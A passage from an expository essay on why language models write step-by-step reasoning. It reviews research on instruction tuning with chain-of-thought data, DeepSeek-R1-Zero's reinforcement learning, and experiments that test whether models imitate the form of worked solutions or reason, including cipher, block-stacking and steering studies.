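A score of 2.4 is about what a bare answer would get, since one matching word against a 60-word reference scores 3.3. Rouge-L roughly indicates whether the model wrote something like a worked solution, but not whether its answer was right. With 1% of reasoning data, the model apparently wrote such solutions when told to, and larger shares added nothing. Worked examples in the prompt had much of the same effect even without the reasoning data, so the tuning mattered most when the model had only an instruction.

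Google's mixture also contained few chains of thought. In *Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models* (2022), Chung and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM and the smaller T5 on a collection called Flan 2022. In *The CoT Collection* (2023), Kim, Joo and colleagues counted 1,827 tasks with direct answers in Flan 2022 and only nine with chains of thought, about half a percent of the total.

In *The Flan Collection*, Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) tested what these few tasks contributed by leaving them out when tuning a T5 model with 3 billion parameters. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult tasks that were not in the mixture, the model's score with chain-of-thought prompts fell from 33.9 to 18.2 without worked examples, and from 35.2 to 12.0 with them. But removing other ingredients lowered scores by similar amounts. For example, removing a set of inverted tasks, in which the model sees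 an answer and has to write the question, lowered the score without worked examples to 15.7.

In a second test, which isolates the cause better, Longpre and colleagues weighted every data source equally and left out one at a time. Leaving out the chain-of-thought data cut the score on five sets of reasoning problems from 41.4 to 29.1. The score stayed between 38.6 and 43.4 when they left out any other source.

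Small models did not reliably learn to respond with steps from so few tasks. Kim and colleagues found that models such as Flan-T5, the tuned version of T5, often wrote no reasoning after "Let's think step by step", so in their tests they had to force these models to write at least eight tokens of reasoning. They then had Codex, an OpenAI model, write 1.84 million explanations for 1,060 tasks, and tuned Flan-T5 on them with the phrase attached.

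On 27 data sets from BIG-Bench Hard, with the models still forced to reason, accuracy rose from 34.1% to 38.4% for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 38.6% to 42.2% for the 11-billion-parameter model. Because forcing had already made the models start reasoning, these gains come from better reasoning or better use of it. But the larger model scored slightly higher, 42.6%, when it answered directly.

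### Rewarding attempts that end in a right answer

Instruction tuning trains a model on example responses, while reinforcement learning has the model write its own attempts and makes the successful ones more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train a model called R1-Zero from its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first tuning the base model on any example responses.

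For each question, the model wrote 16 attempts, sampled from its own probabilities. A program then gave each attempt two rewards of equal weight. One was for a correct final answer, which the program could check against a known result or by running tests on code. The other was for the format, which required the reasoning and the answer to appear in separate marked sections. The training algorithm, called group relative policy optimization, then compared each attempt's total reward rᵢ with the rest of its group:

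Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

If four of the 16 attempts are right and all 16 follow the format, each right attempt gets A = 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The update raises the probability of the tokens in attempts with a positive A and lowers the probability of the tokens in the others. Each update can gain only a limited amount from changing these probabilities, and a penalty keeps the model close to a reference copy, which DeepSeek replaced every 400 updates. DeepSeek made 10,400 updates, each using 32 questions.

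During this training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses also grew steadily longer and began to include checks and alternative approaches. None of the rewards depended on length, so the responses presumably grew partly because longer attempts succeeded more often.

But responses don't always get longer. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) tuned a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 512 correct solutions, then trained it with the same kind of algorithm. Its accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%, while its average response shrank from 2,466 tokens to 767. Attempts that reached the length limit received no reward, which favored short ones.

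DeepSeek told R1-Zero from the start of training to write reasoning before an answer. The company put every question into a template that described a conversation between a user and an assistant, in which the assistant "first thinks about the reasoning process in the mind" and then gives the answer. This is a step-by-step instruction in different words, and the base model had to respond to it before training had any output to reward.

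The model's initial success rate matters because the algorithm learns only from differences in reward within a group of 16 attempts. If all 16 earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from them. R1-Zero started with a 15.6% success rate on the AIME, and at that rate about 93% of groups would contain at least one success. At a rate of 0.1%, fewer than 2% would.

The format reward also encouraged a reasoning section whether or not the reasoning helped. Once every attempt in a group has one, the format reward is the same for all of them and drops out of the advantage A, which then depends only on whether the answer is correct. R1-Zero is therefore good evidence that reinforcement learning can make chains of thought longer and more successful. But it can't show why a base model starts a chain when told to, since the method relied on the model already doing so at the first update.

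DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero for its answers and format but not for its steps, and the model's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek first tuned the base model on thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style. It then used reinforcement learning, followed by more tuning on the model's best attempts and other material, which came to about 800,000 samples according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). A second round of reinforcement learning added rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness.

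DeepSeek found that worked examples in the prompt consistently made R1 do worse, and advises users to describe the problem and the output format directly. The examples may lead R1 away from the kind of chain of reasoning it has learned to write. In the 2022 results, by contrast, worked examples beat the bare instruction.

### Reasoning written by other models

Even R1-Zero's base model may have learned from other models' reasoning. DeepSeek trained it on web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add synthetic text. But some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and DeepSeek acknowledges that the base model may have learned from them indirectly. DeepSeek also reports that the training text included a large amount of mathematics and code, which exposed the model to "a significant volume of reasoning trace data". DeepSeek doesn't estimate how much of the text other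 models had written.

Other developers have added such reasoning on purpose, often during mid-training, a stage of training on selected text between general pretraining and tuning. According to *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025), the prevailing methods add large amounts of synthetic chains of thought to this text. For the open model K2-V2, developers gathered over 250 million different mathematics problems for this purpose. The solutions came from other reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B (*K2-V2*, 2025).

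*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) assumes that ordinary pretraining text "lacks explicit reasoning traces" and describes a way to have a model insert thoughts into it. No one has measured how much step-by-step reasoning the web contains, but Kou and colleagues found a way to track one sign of it through the training of individual models.

Reasoning models often write "wait" before they reconsider a step. DeepSeek had reported a sudden increase in the word during R1-Zero's training and presented it as evidence that the model was developing new ways to reason. Kou and colleagues counted the word in 18 cases in which developers had applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model that hardly used it. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but the word stayed almost absent in 17 of the 18 cases. By contrast, 13 of 14 such base models began to use it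 after tuning on written reasoning.

OLMo-3's developers released the model's intermediate stages. In this model, the word appeared 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens after general pretraining and 4.03 times after mid-training, which included written reasoning. Its MATH-500 score rose from 0.1% to 35.7% over the same stage. The comparison can't separate the effect of the written reasoning from that of the other mid-training text.

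Newer base models often use the word before anyone has tuned them. In tests by Kou and colleagues, the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 base models almost never used it, but all four Qwen3.5 base models used it between 0.93 and 1.96 times per 1,000 tokens. This suggests that the Qwen3.5 training text contained more reasoning of this kind, but it doesn't show whether Alibaba added it deliberately or collected it from the web.

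The word "wait" isn't necessary for reasoning, since 17 models improved without it. Reinforcement learning can also change how a model uses a word it learned in earlier training. Kou and colleagues gave OLMo-3 partial solutions, some with a deliberate arithmetic error, and let it continue. Before reinforcement learning, it soon wrote "wait" after 47.1% of the solutions with an error and 19.9% of the correct ones. Afterward, the figures were 73.7% and 25.4%. The model had become better at noticing errors, but it also raised a few more false alarms.

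Including reasoning data early in training seems to have a lasting effect. In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) trained four models with 8 billion parameters from scratch, each on a trillion tokens. Questions with reasoned answers made up a fifth of the training text for three of the models and none of it for the fourth. After tuning and reinforcement learning, the three models led by 19% on difficult tests, and the fourth did not catch up even with additional tuning.

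These practices make base models less distinct from tuned ones. A base model from 2026 may have seen millions of questions followed by reasoning, even though it was trained only to predict the next token. If it reasons in steps when told to, that no longer shows that training on ordinary human writing is enough to produce this behavior.

### Why so little training carries over to new tasks

This view explains a great deal about current products. It fits the finding of Ariel and colleagues that models often write steps without being asked and sometimes when told not to. Developers have trained models to imitate many responses that include steps, and probably far fewer responses to users who forbade steps.

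It is harder to explain why so few examples have such a wide effect. Training on twelve reasoning data sets changed how Meta's model responded to two others. Kou and colleagues trained a small model on only 64 solutions with sentences that opened with "Wait", and it then wrote the word 1.6 times per 1,000 tokens on other problems. Kim and colleagues also tested their models on tasks outside the 1,060 used in training. Tuning trains a model to give the right response to the requests in the tuning data, but the loss doesn't determine what the model should do with a different kind of request.

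In the OPT-IML experiment, two rules fit the training data equally well, because every prompt in the reasoning data sets included the instruction. The model could have learned to write steps whenever a request told it to, or whenever a question resembled those in the reasoning data sets. Testing on GSM8K doesn't fully separate the two rules, because GSM8K consists of mathematics problems and the training data included two other collections of them. A better experiment would include the instruction with half of the questions in every data set, pair the rest with answers that have no steps, and then test the model on a very different task, with and without the instruction.

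Theories of learning from written steps don't settle this question. Takanami and Pehlevan show when a model can continue a procedure for more steps than its training examples contained, but their theory draws every training and test task from the same distribution of linear regression problems.

The best explanation is probably that tuning mostly teaches a model when to use an ability it already has. Meta's model got the full gain from a 1% share of reasoning data. Four times as much should have helped more if the data had taught the model to reason. The 1% share was roughly 20 million tokens, while the base model had learned from 180 billion different tokens. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) supports this explanation with controlled experiments, in which models could carry reasoning over to new contexts only if pretraining had included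 some exposure to those contexts. If this explanation is right, tuning gets models to start writing steps, but the steps would be sound mostly because of pretraining.

Later training also cannot be the original source of the effect. Codex generated the explanations that Kim and colleagues used, and DeepSeek-R1 generated some of those for K2-V2, but the first models to write chains of thought had no model-written explanations to learn from. Kojima and colleagues tested PaLM without instruction tuning, and the instruction to reason step by step still more than tripled its accuracy on GSM8K.

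## The view that models copy the form of worked solutions

If models learned to write steps from human text, they may have learned only what worked solutions look like. On this view, an instruction or an example makes a model imitate that form. Shao and Cheng (2025), in *CoT is Not True Reasoning*, call this "constrained imitation" and argue that "Let's think step by step" leads the model to reproduce passages in which someone explains a problem or breaks it into parts. Such passages usually end in right answers in the training text, so writing one makes a right answer more likely, even if the model doesn't understand why one step follows from another.

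This view and the view that an instruction identifies a kind of text explain in much the same way why a model begins to write steps. They differ on whether the reasoning is sound. Shao and Cheng reserve the term "true reasoning" for a process that handles abstract symbols, detects its own inconsistencies and succeeds on problems structurally unlike those in training. They say that a model can add three-digit numbers because its training data contains many examples of people carrying digits, but that it would probably fail at arithmetic in a radically unfamiliar notation. They report no experiments, but other researchers have tested what models learn from examples and how well they do on unfamiliar problems.

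### Examples with bad reasoning

If worked examples teach a model how to reason, examples with bad reasoning should make it reason worse. *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Wang, Min and colleagues, 2022) tested this by rewriting the eight arithmetic examples from Wei and colleagues. The new versions kept the facts from each question and the correct final answer, but made the steps between them invalid. In one example, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35.

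| | Valid example | Invalid example |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Leah has 32, her sister 42 | Leah has 32, her sister 42 |
| First step | 32 + 42 = 74 in total | 42 − 32 = 10 more for the sister |
| Second step | 74 − 35 = 39 left | 10 + 35 = 45, then 45 − 6 = 39 left |
| Answer | 39 | 39 |

The 6 in the invalid example has no basis in the question or the earlier steps. The researchers also tried examples with their parts scrambled, and examples whose steps used different people, objects and numbers from those in the question. They tested four models on 800 GSM8K questions.

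| Examples in the prompt | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 | PaLM | Flan-PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answers | 15.4% | 15.2% | 15.0% | 21.8% |
| Valid steps | 48.5% | 54.5% | 37.0% | 63.8% |
| Invalid steps | 39.5% | 51.5% | 31.8% | 64.4% |
| Scrambled steps | 23.1% | 31.0% | 24.1% | 64.2% |
| Steps unrelated to the question | 11.0% | 16.2% | 16.4% | 64.5% |

With text-davinci-002, examples with invalid steps kept 73% of the gain that valid steps gave over examples with only answers. Yet the model's own steps were almost always valid when its answer was right, and its wrong answers involved the same kinds of mistakes as after valid examples. This counts against the simplest version of the imitation view, since a model that only copied its prompt would have written invalid steps like 45 − 6.

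Wang, Min and colleagues conclude that the models had already learned to solve such problems in training and that the examples mainly gave them a format. Flan-PaLM's results support this conclusion. This version of PaLM was tuned on written solutions to such problems, and none of the changes to the examples made much difference to its performance. The other models did copy some features of the examples. When the examples contained unrelated steps, text-davinci-002 wrote irrelevant reasoning, often about cats and dogs or passengers and buses, for 15 of the 20 questions the researchers checked.

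Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022), in *Text and Patterns*, separately changed the numbers, equations and wording of worked examples. Their main model, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters, scored 10.1% on GSM8K when the examples gave only answers and 27.4% with ordinary worked examples. Replacing the numbers in the worked examples with Greek letters, as in α + λ = π, barely lowered the score, to 25.7%. With wrong equations, such as 5 + 3 = 7, the model scored 24.4%. But when the examples contained only equations and no words, the score fell to 10.0%, about the same as with answers alone.

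Removing the words from the examples can lead the model to a wrong answer. In one question, a crocodile grows 8 inches in 4 years, and the model has to say how much it will grow in 13. After ordinary examples, the model worked out that the crocodile grows 2 inches a year and answered 26. After examples with only equations, it wrote 8 × 13 = 104. This equation looks like part of a solution, but the model had skipped the sentence where it would have divided to find the yearly growth.

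Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh conclude from results like these that the steps mainly show a model which symbols to repeat in its answer, and may not teach it how to solve the task. The later *What Makes Chain-of-Thought Prompting Effective?* (Madaan, Hermann and Yazdanbakhsh, 2023) argues more cautiously that the steps efficiently convey what the task is, and that the model fills in missing common-sense knowledge.

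Correct content mattered much more on a different task, judging whether a sentence about an athlete was plausible. The examples named the athlete's sport, then the sport the activity belongs to, and answered yes if the two matched. Correct examples raised accuracy from 71.1% to 93.7%. Examples that named the wrong sport lowered it to 46.0%, slightly worse than guessing. So the finding that validity hardly matters doesn't hold for every task. A model may ignore a wrong sum because it has a strong tendency to add correctly, but it may have no similar tendency to correct for examples that break the link between the steps and the answer.

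The form of a solution is also more than its vocabulary and length. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) describes models trained on long written solutions that the researchers had altered. Deleting, inserting or shuffling whole steps reduced accuracy far more than changing the content within steps. Models trained on solutions with inserted steps wrote longer replies with more words typical of reasoning, but their accuracy fell to or below the original model's. These models needed to imitate the way each step follows from the last, which is part of a solution's logic as well as its form.

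Yang, Zhao and Li (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models*, found signs of both copying and comprehension when they gave models examples from the wrong task. In the models' answers, words that mark the order of steps, such as "first" and "so", tended to match the examples, while the numbers tended to match the question. With these examples, closer imitation was associated with higher accuracy. The evidence is weak because they used only 50 questions from each data set, but it suggests that copying a format and understanding a question can work together.

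### Taller stacks of blocks

Familiar word problems can't show whether a model is using a general method or a well-learned pattern, because both lead to the right answer. *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) used Blocksworld, a standard planning test about rearranging blocks. In the paper's simplest version, every block starts on the table and the goal is one stack in a given order. A solver only has to find the bottom block and keep adding the next one.

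The worked examples showed stacks of two or three blocks, and the test problems went up to 20 blocks. One set of examples explained how to check each move in any planning problem. Another showed how to solve any Blocksworld problem by taking every stack apart and then building the new ones. The narrowest set showed only how to build a stack from blocks on the table. The results table gives accuracy on 261 of these simple stacking problems.

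| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4-Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 3.8% | 19.1% | 10.0% |
| Step-by-step instruction | 5.0% | 21.0% | 10.3% |
| Examples for any planning problem | 6.9% | 15.3% | 4.6% |
| Examples for any Blocksworld problem | 51.3% | 37.1% | 37.1% |
| Examples for building one stack | 59.3% | 40.6% | 24.5% |

Accuracy fell sharply as the stacks grew, whatever the prompt. Stechly and colleagues conclude that the models matched patterns instead of learning a procedure from the examples, because the same procedure works for three blocks and for 20. *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (2025) similarly reports that leading models given worked examples of planning produced answers that had the right style but often failed.

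The loss of accuracy on tall stacks is good evidence that the models had no reliable general method. The claim that only very specific examples help has less support, because GPT-4 kept most of its gain with the method for any Blocksworld problem, and Claude 3 Opus did better with that method than with the narrow one.

The instruction alone had almost no effect on block stacking, but it helped GPT-4-Turbo on more familiar kinds of problems, raising its accuracy from 24.1% to 56.1% at simplifying arithmetic expressions and from 10.0% to 52.5% at joining the last letters of words. The imitation view predicts this if the training text contains many worked calculations and few explanations of how to stack blocks, but any theory that traces the steps to training text predicts the same.

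Stechly and colleagues tested whether models fail on long problems because small mistakes add up. They gave five models all 118 one-step calculations that can occur in their arithmetic problems. Every model got them all right, but GPT-4-Turbo still failed on long expressions, so the researchers attribute its failures to a poor grasp of the procedure. Their test doesn't quite establish this, because simplifying a long expression also requires finding the right pair of numbers and copying everything else exactly, and the model could have made mistakes in doing either.

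GPT-4-Turbo's performance did carry over to much longer problems on one of their tasks, tracking whether a coin is heads or tails. Its accuracy was perfect up to four flips and stayed above 90% until the problems reached 31 flips.

### A cipher that separates memory from method

A shift cipher moves every letter forward by a fixed number of places in the alphabet. With a shift of 3, CAT becomes FDW. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, had GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B decode seven-letter words encoded with each of the 25 possible shifts. A worked example showed the models how to decode one letter at a time.

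The task can distinguish memorization from rule-following because the most common shift is also the hardest. People on internet forums often use a shift of 13 to hide puzzle answers, so it appears in training data far more than any other shift. But decoding it means counting 13 places in either direction, while decoding a shift of 25 only requires moving each letter forward one place. A model that followed the rule exactly would have perfect accuracy at every shift. One that relied only on memory would have high accuracy only at common shifts such as 13. If a model followed the rule but sometimes made mistakes, its accuracy would be lowest near 13 and rise again toward 25.

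GPT-4 showed signs of both memorization and error-prone rule-following. It scored zero on most shifts without steps and averaged 32% with them. Accuracy fell as the shift grew to 12, jumped at 13, and recovered at the largest shifts. The other two models showed similar trends.

Slips in counting would produce this curve. Suppose the model counts m places for each letter, where m is the smaller of n and 26 − n for a shift of n, and gets each place right with probability r. It then gets a seven-letter word right with probability r⁷ᵐ. If r is 0.99, this is 93% for a shift of 1 or 25, but only 43% for a shift of 12. Stored solutions alone would not make accuracy depend on m in this way.

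GPT-4 was also more accurate when the answer was more likely, with accuracy ranging from 26% for nonsense strings to 70% for common words. Sometimes its answer didn't match its own steps. For example, after working out the letters S, T, A and Z, a model may write "STAY" because that is a word. In 55 of 100 cases with common words and a shift of 13, GPT-4 got at least one letter wrong in its steps but still reached the right answer. This happened once with nonsense strings and a shift of 4.

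Prabhakar and colleagues conclude that the models do reason, but that their reasoning is noisy and influenced by memory and probability. This position fits the evidence better than the imitation view or its opposite. GPT-4 was almost perfect at an equivalent task that used numbers instead of letters, so it could do the necessary arithmetic but didn't reliably apply it to the alphabet.

### Models trained on letter puzzles

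Nobody outside the developers knows exactly what GPT-4 was trained on, so no test of it can fully separate problems in its training data from new ones. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, avoided this difficulty by training their own models from scratch, with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters. The models learned two operations on short strings of letters. One moves each letter 13 places through the alphabet, and the other moves the first letter of the string to the end. Each problem applies two operations in a row, and the model writes the intermediate string before the answer.

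The models got both the intermediate string and the answer right 100% of the time on combinations of operations from their training, 0.01% of the time on a new combination of the same two operations, and 0% of the time when the test included an operation they had never seen. Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, often adding or dropping letters to make four.

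In one test, the new combination was to move the first letter to the end twice, which turns APPL into PPLA and then PLAP. The models wrote the right intermediate string but almost always gave a wrong answer. The researchers attribute this to the models following the most similar combination from training. In another test, the models had learned two operations in one order and had to apply them in the other. They wrote the wrong intermediate string every time but still got the right answer, because the order doesn't affect the result.

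Zhao, Tan and colleagues infer that step-by-step reasoning is "a brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. They support this with a bound on the expected error in a test:

test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ + B√(log(1/δ)/2n).

B is the largest possible error on one problem, n is the number of training examples, and δ is the permitted chance that the bound fails. Δ measures how far the test problems differ from the training problems, from 0 for the same distribution to 1 for no overlap. But an upper limit on error can't show that a model must fail. For a combination that never occurs in training, Δ is 1 and the bound is more than 2B, even though no error can exceed B. The case against the models therefore depends on the experiments.

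The most obvious objection is that training on so few combinations does little to teach a model that operations can combine freely. Pan and colleagues describe experiments on transformers that had to combine two facts without writing out intermediate steps. The models first memorized their training examples and, after much more training, switched to a general method. They switched sooner when the training data contained more combined facts for each single fact. A model's failure after narrow training may therefore be due more to the training than to a limit on what such models can learn.

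*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) shows that models trained from scratch aren't always limited to the problem lengths they saw in training. A small transformer, rewarded only for correct final answers on problems that needed at most four steps, generalized to problems needing up to 11. The result depends on suitable training data, and the model repeats one kind of step instead of combining different ones. *In- and Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports that, when models plan routes on maps, the format of the steps they learned affects how well they do on unfamiliar maps.

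Another result from Zhao, Tan and colleagues supports a less pessimistic reading. Further training on about 0.015% of the unseen data was enough for their models to handle a new combination of operations quickly. The researchers take this as evidence that the models need to see similar patterns, but so little data could hardly have taught the operations themselves. The models had probably learned those already and only had to learn that they could be combined in this way.

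Results from these small models may also not apply to large ones. To check, the researchers finetuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 14 billion on the same puzzles, and found similar trends. But this mostly tests what the models learned from finetuning, so it doesn't show how far a commercial model's much broader training carries over to a new problem.

### What counts as a template

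The best evidence against a strong imitation view is that leading models now solve research problems that nobody had solved before, so their training text can't have contained complete solutions to copy. Shao and Cheng predict that models will have little ability to solve novel problems that are structurally unlike those in training. That prediction now looks wrong, unless every one of these research problems resembles a training problem in some hidden way.

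A defender can reply that models imitate smaller pieces, such as a standard way to rewrite an equation or split a proof into cases, and combine them. This is plausible, and it fits the influential documents that Ruis and colleagues found. But human mathematicians also learn standard moves from others and combine them. If the pieces are small enough and can be combined freely enough, the imitation view makes no prediction that conflicts with a theory of learned reasoning. The view is more useful if it claims only that models tend to fall back on familiar patterns when a problem looks like one they know. *From Harm to Help* (2025) finds that even reasoning models often copy the steps of a worked example, and sometimes its conclusion, when the example shares much of its wording with the question.

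### Whether the reasoning is in the text at all

All these experiments treat the written steps as the reasoning. Wang (2026) argues in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* that researchers should instead study a model's hidden states, the internal numbers it computes for each token. Wang compares three explanations of why extra steps improve answers: the content of the text, changes in the hidden states, and additional computation of any kind.

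Wang favors an explanation based on hidden states for two main reasons. Researchers can sometimes use these states to predict whether an answer will be correct before the model writes the relevant reasoning. They can also improve answers by changing a few internal features, without asking for steps. Extra computation alone doesn't explain why those particular features matter, although gains from filler tokens show that it plays some part. Wang offers this explanation as a default assumption that future experiments could overturn, and accepts that written steps can be essential in tasks that force a model to rely on them.

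If most of the reasoning happens in a model's hidden states, the model could in principle reason without writing any steps. The benefit of reasoning would then be a poor explanation of why models write steps, and imitation of human text would be a more natural one.

The cipher experiments show, however, that the written steps also help the model reach its answer. Prabhakar and colleagues told GPT-4 to work out each letter but write an asterisk in its place. Its accuracy fell to about the level it had with no steps. Hidden states must have produced each letter in the ordinary version too, but GPT-4 apparently needed the written letters to put the word together.

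## Whether the ability exists before instruction tuning

Researchers disagree about whether training after pretraining teaches a model to reason step by step or brings out reasoning it had already learned from ordinary text. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) takes a strong version of the second position, arguing that finetuning on a few examples only teaches a model to "format its existing reasoning ability" as a chain of thought, and that pretraining limits what any later method can achieve.

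### Untuned GPT-3 and PaLM

In 2022, Kojima and colleagues tried the step-by-step instruction on untuned models as well as tuned ones. The table gives accuracy on MultiArith.

| Model | Later training | Direct answer | Step-by-step instruction | Eight worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion parameters | None | 1.5% | 2.3% | 6.3% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | None | 3.3% | 19.0% | 44.3% |
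| text-davinci-001 | Instruction tuning | 8.0% | 47.8% | 36.8% |
| text-davinci-002 | Instruction tuning | 17.7% | 78.7% | 93.0% |

The instruction clearly helped the largest untuned GPT-3, though much less than it helped the tuned models. Untuned models with 13 billion parameters or fewer gained almost nothing. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, so it could not have learned to respond to the instruction from chains of thought that later models wrote.

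With the instruction, text-davinci-001 was right more than twice as often as the untuned GPT-3, but with worked examples it did slightly worse. Tuning seems to have mainly taught the model to respond to the instruction by working through the problem, since better arithmetic reasoning should have raised both scores. Text-davinci-002 improved with both kinds of prompt, so its reasoning had probably improved as well.

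The instruction had a larger effect on untuned PaLM. It raised the largest version's accuracy from 25.5% to 66.1% on MultiArith and from 23.4% to 36.1% on AQUA-RAT, a set of multiple-choice algebra questions. On SVAMP, a set of simpler word problems, accuracy was 63.1% with or without the instruction.

The same year, however, Chung and colleagues found that untuned PaLM did not benefit from the instruction on BIG-Bench Hard, while their tuned version did. They pointed out that the earlier successes with untuned PaLM were all on mathematical word problems. Textbooks and websites contain many worked solutions to such problems, but probably far fewer to the logic puzzles and symbol games in BIG-Bench Hard. The difference in tasks may explain much of the disagreement.

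The format of the prompt can also matter. Kojima and colleagues placed the sentence at the start of the answer, and a base model may not respond to the same words when they are given as a request. Scoring is another possible cause, because the score can depend heavily on the phrase that calls for the final answer. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, text-davinci-002's accuracy without steps was 12.7% with one phrase and 54.3% with another. An untuned model has not learned where to put its answer, so a scoring rule that accepts it only in a fixed place can count sound reasoning as a failure. Running untuned PaLM on both sets of tasks, with both formats and both scoring rules, would show how much each difference contributes.

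### Ten ways to begin an answer

Low accuracy can mean that a model can't reason about a problem, or only that it rarely starts to. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, separate the two by splitting a reply into its opening c and its continuation y. For a question x,

p(c, y | x) = p(c | x) · p(y | x, c).

If instruction tuning brings out an existing ability, it should mainly raise p(c | x), the probability of an opening c given the prompt x, for openings that lead into step-by-step reasoning. If tuning creates the ability, it should change p(y | x, c), the probability of what follows the opening, so that the tuned model reasons well after an opening where the base model could not.

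One way to test this is to choose the opening for the model. Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, gave base models a question after the letter Q, followed by the letter A, with no instruction and no examples. They took the ten most likely first tokens of the answer, and let the model continue from each by greedy decoding. This produced ten replies, and they kept the one with the most confident answer. They measured confidence as

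Δ = (1/n) Σₜ [p₁(t) − p₂(t)],

where n is the number of tokens in the answer, and p₁(t) and p₂(t) are the probabilities of the most likely and second most likely tokens at position t of the answer. A value near 1 means the model saw no serious alternative.

In one GSM8K problem, Kylar wants 16 glasses at $5 each, but every second glass costs only 60% of that price. With greedy decoding, the base version of Google's PaLM-2 Large answered "$60.00", with a confidence of 0.029. Several other openings for the reply also led straight to 60. The tenth most likely opening led to a worked solution, which multiplied 16 by 5 to get 80, subtracted 16 for the 40% discount on eight glasses, and answered 64 with a confidence of 0.994. A majority vote among the replies would have chosen the wrong answer.

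| Method, with untuned models on GSM8K | Mistral-7B | PaLM-2 Large |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 9.9% | 34.8% |
| Ten sampled replies, most common answer | 12.9% | 40.6% |
| Ten openings, most confident answer | 25.1% | 63.2% |
| Step-by-step instruction, one reply | 17.5% | 75.1% |

The instruction-tuned PaLM-2 Large scored 67.8%, so the base model came close to it with no instruction and no further training. Ordinary sampling helped much less because the model nearly always began with a direct answer. Considering lower-ranked first tokens made less difference in the tuned model, because tuning had already moved most chains of thought to the first few places. This is what the bringing-out view predicts. The last row of the table supports that view even more strongly, since the base model with one added sentence did better than the tuned model without one.

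The comparison somewhat favors the base model over the tuned model, because the base model had ten attempts and a method for choosing among them. The confidence measure may also partly detect whether the model has already written its answer, since repeating 64 takes little reasoning once the working contains "80 − 16 = 64". If so, the measure would be a good way to find chains of thought, but weaker evidence that the model can distinguish correct reasoning from incorrect reasoning. On the first 100 GSM8K questions, the most confident reply contained a chain of thought 88% of the time.

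Correct chains were scarce on more artificial tasks. Choosing among ten openings raised PaLM-2 Large's accuracy from 70% to 94% when it had to track a coin through two possible flips, but only from 48% to 55% with four. On the hardest arithmetic expressions, accuracy rose from 0% to 16%. The model often calculated from left to right instead of following the order of operations. Wang and Zhou found that it could produce correct chains when a solution needed one or two steps, but struggled with three or more. They concluded that worked examples teach the model a procedure on such tasks, while on familiar problems they mostly bring out one it already has.

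### Steering a base model through a solution

Choosing the first token tests only how a reply begins. To test what happens later, researchers can intervene in the model's internal activations, a method known as steering. If h is the list of numbers that a layer has computed for a token, steering replaces it with

h + a · v,

where v is a fixed vector and a sets the strength. The rest of the computation then proceeds as usual. If adding v reliably makes the model check its work, for example, then the model must already contain some machinery for checking that v can set off.

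*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2026) used steering to build a hybrid of a base model and a reasoning model. The base model writes the text. At each step, the researchers compare its preferred next token with the reasoning model's. If the two agree, the hybrid writes that token. If they differ, a small network called a sparse autoencoder takes the reasoning model's activations and assigns them to one of 5 to 15 kinds of reasoning, such as verifying a result or setting a subgoal. The researchers then add the vector for that kind of reasoning to the base model's activations, a little over a third of the way through its layers, and let the base model choose the token.

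They had found these vectors by optimization. Each vector was the one that best made the base model predict the reasoning model's next token at places where the two disagreed. They measured the result as the share of the gap in accuracy that the hybrid recovered:

recovery = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base).

For four models trained only by reinforcement learning, the hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap, averaged over GSM8K and two sets of competition problems, while steering only about 5–12% of the tokens. For four models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning (distillation), the paper reports an average of 11%, but averaging its detailed results over all three tests, as for the 76% figure, gives about 8.5%.

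The clearest comparison uses three reasoning models built on the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B. The table gives their results on MATH-500.

| Reasoning model | Later training | Base model | Hybrid | Reasoning model | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 59.8% |
| R1-Distill | Distillation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 14.8% |
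| QwQ | Distillation-style tuning, then reinforcement learning | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14.3% |

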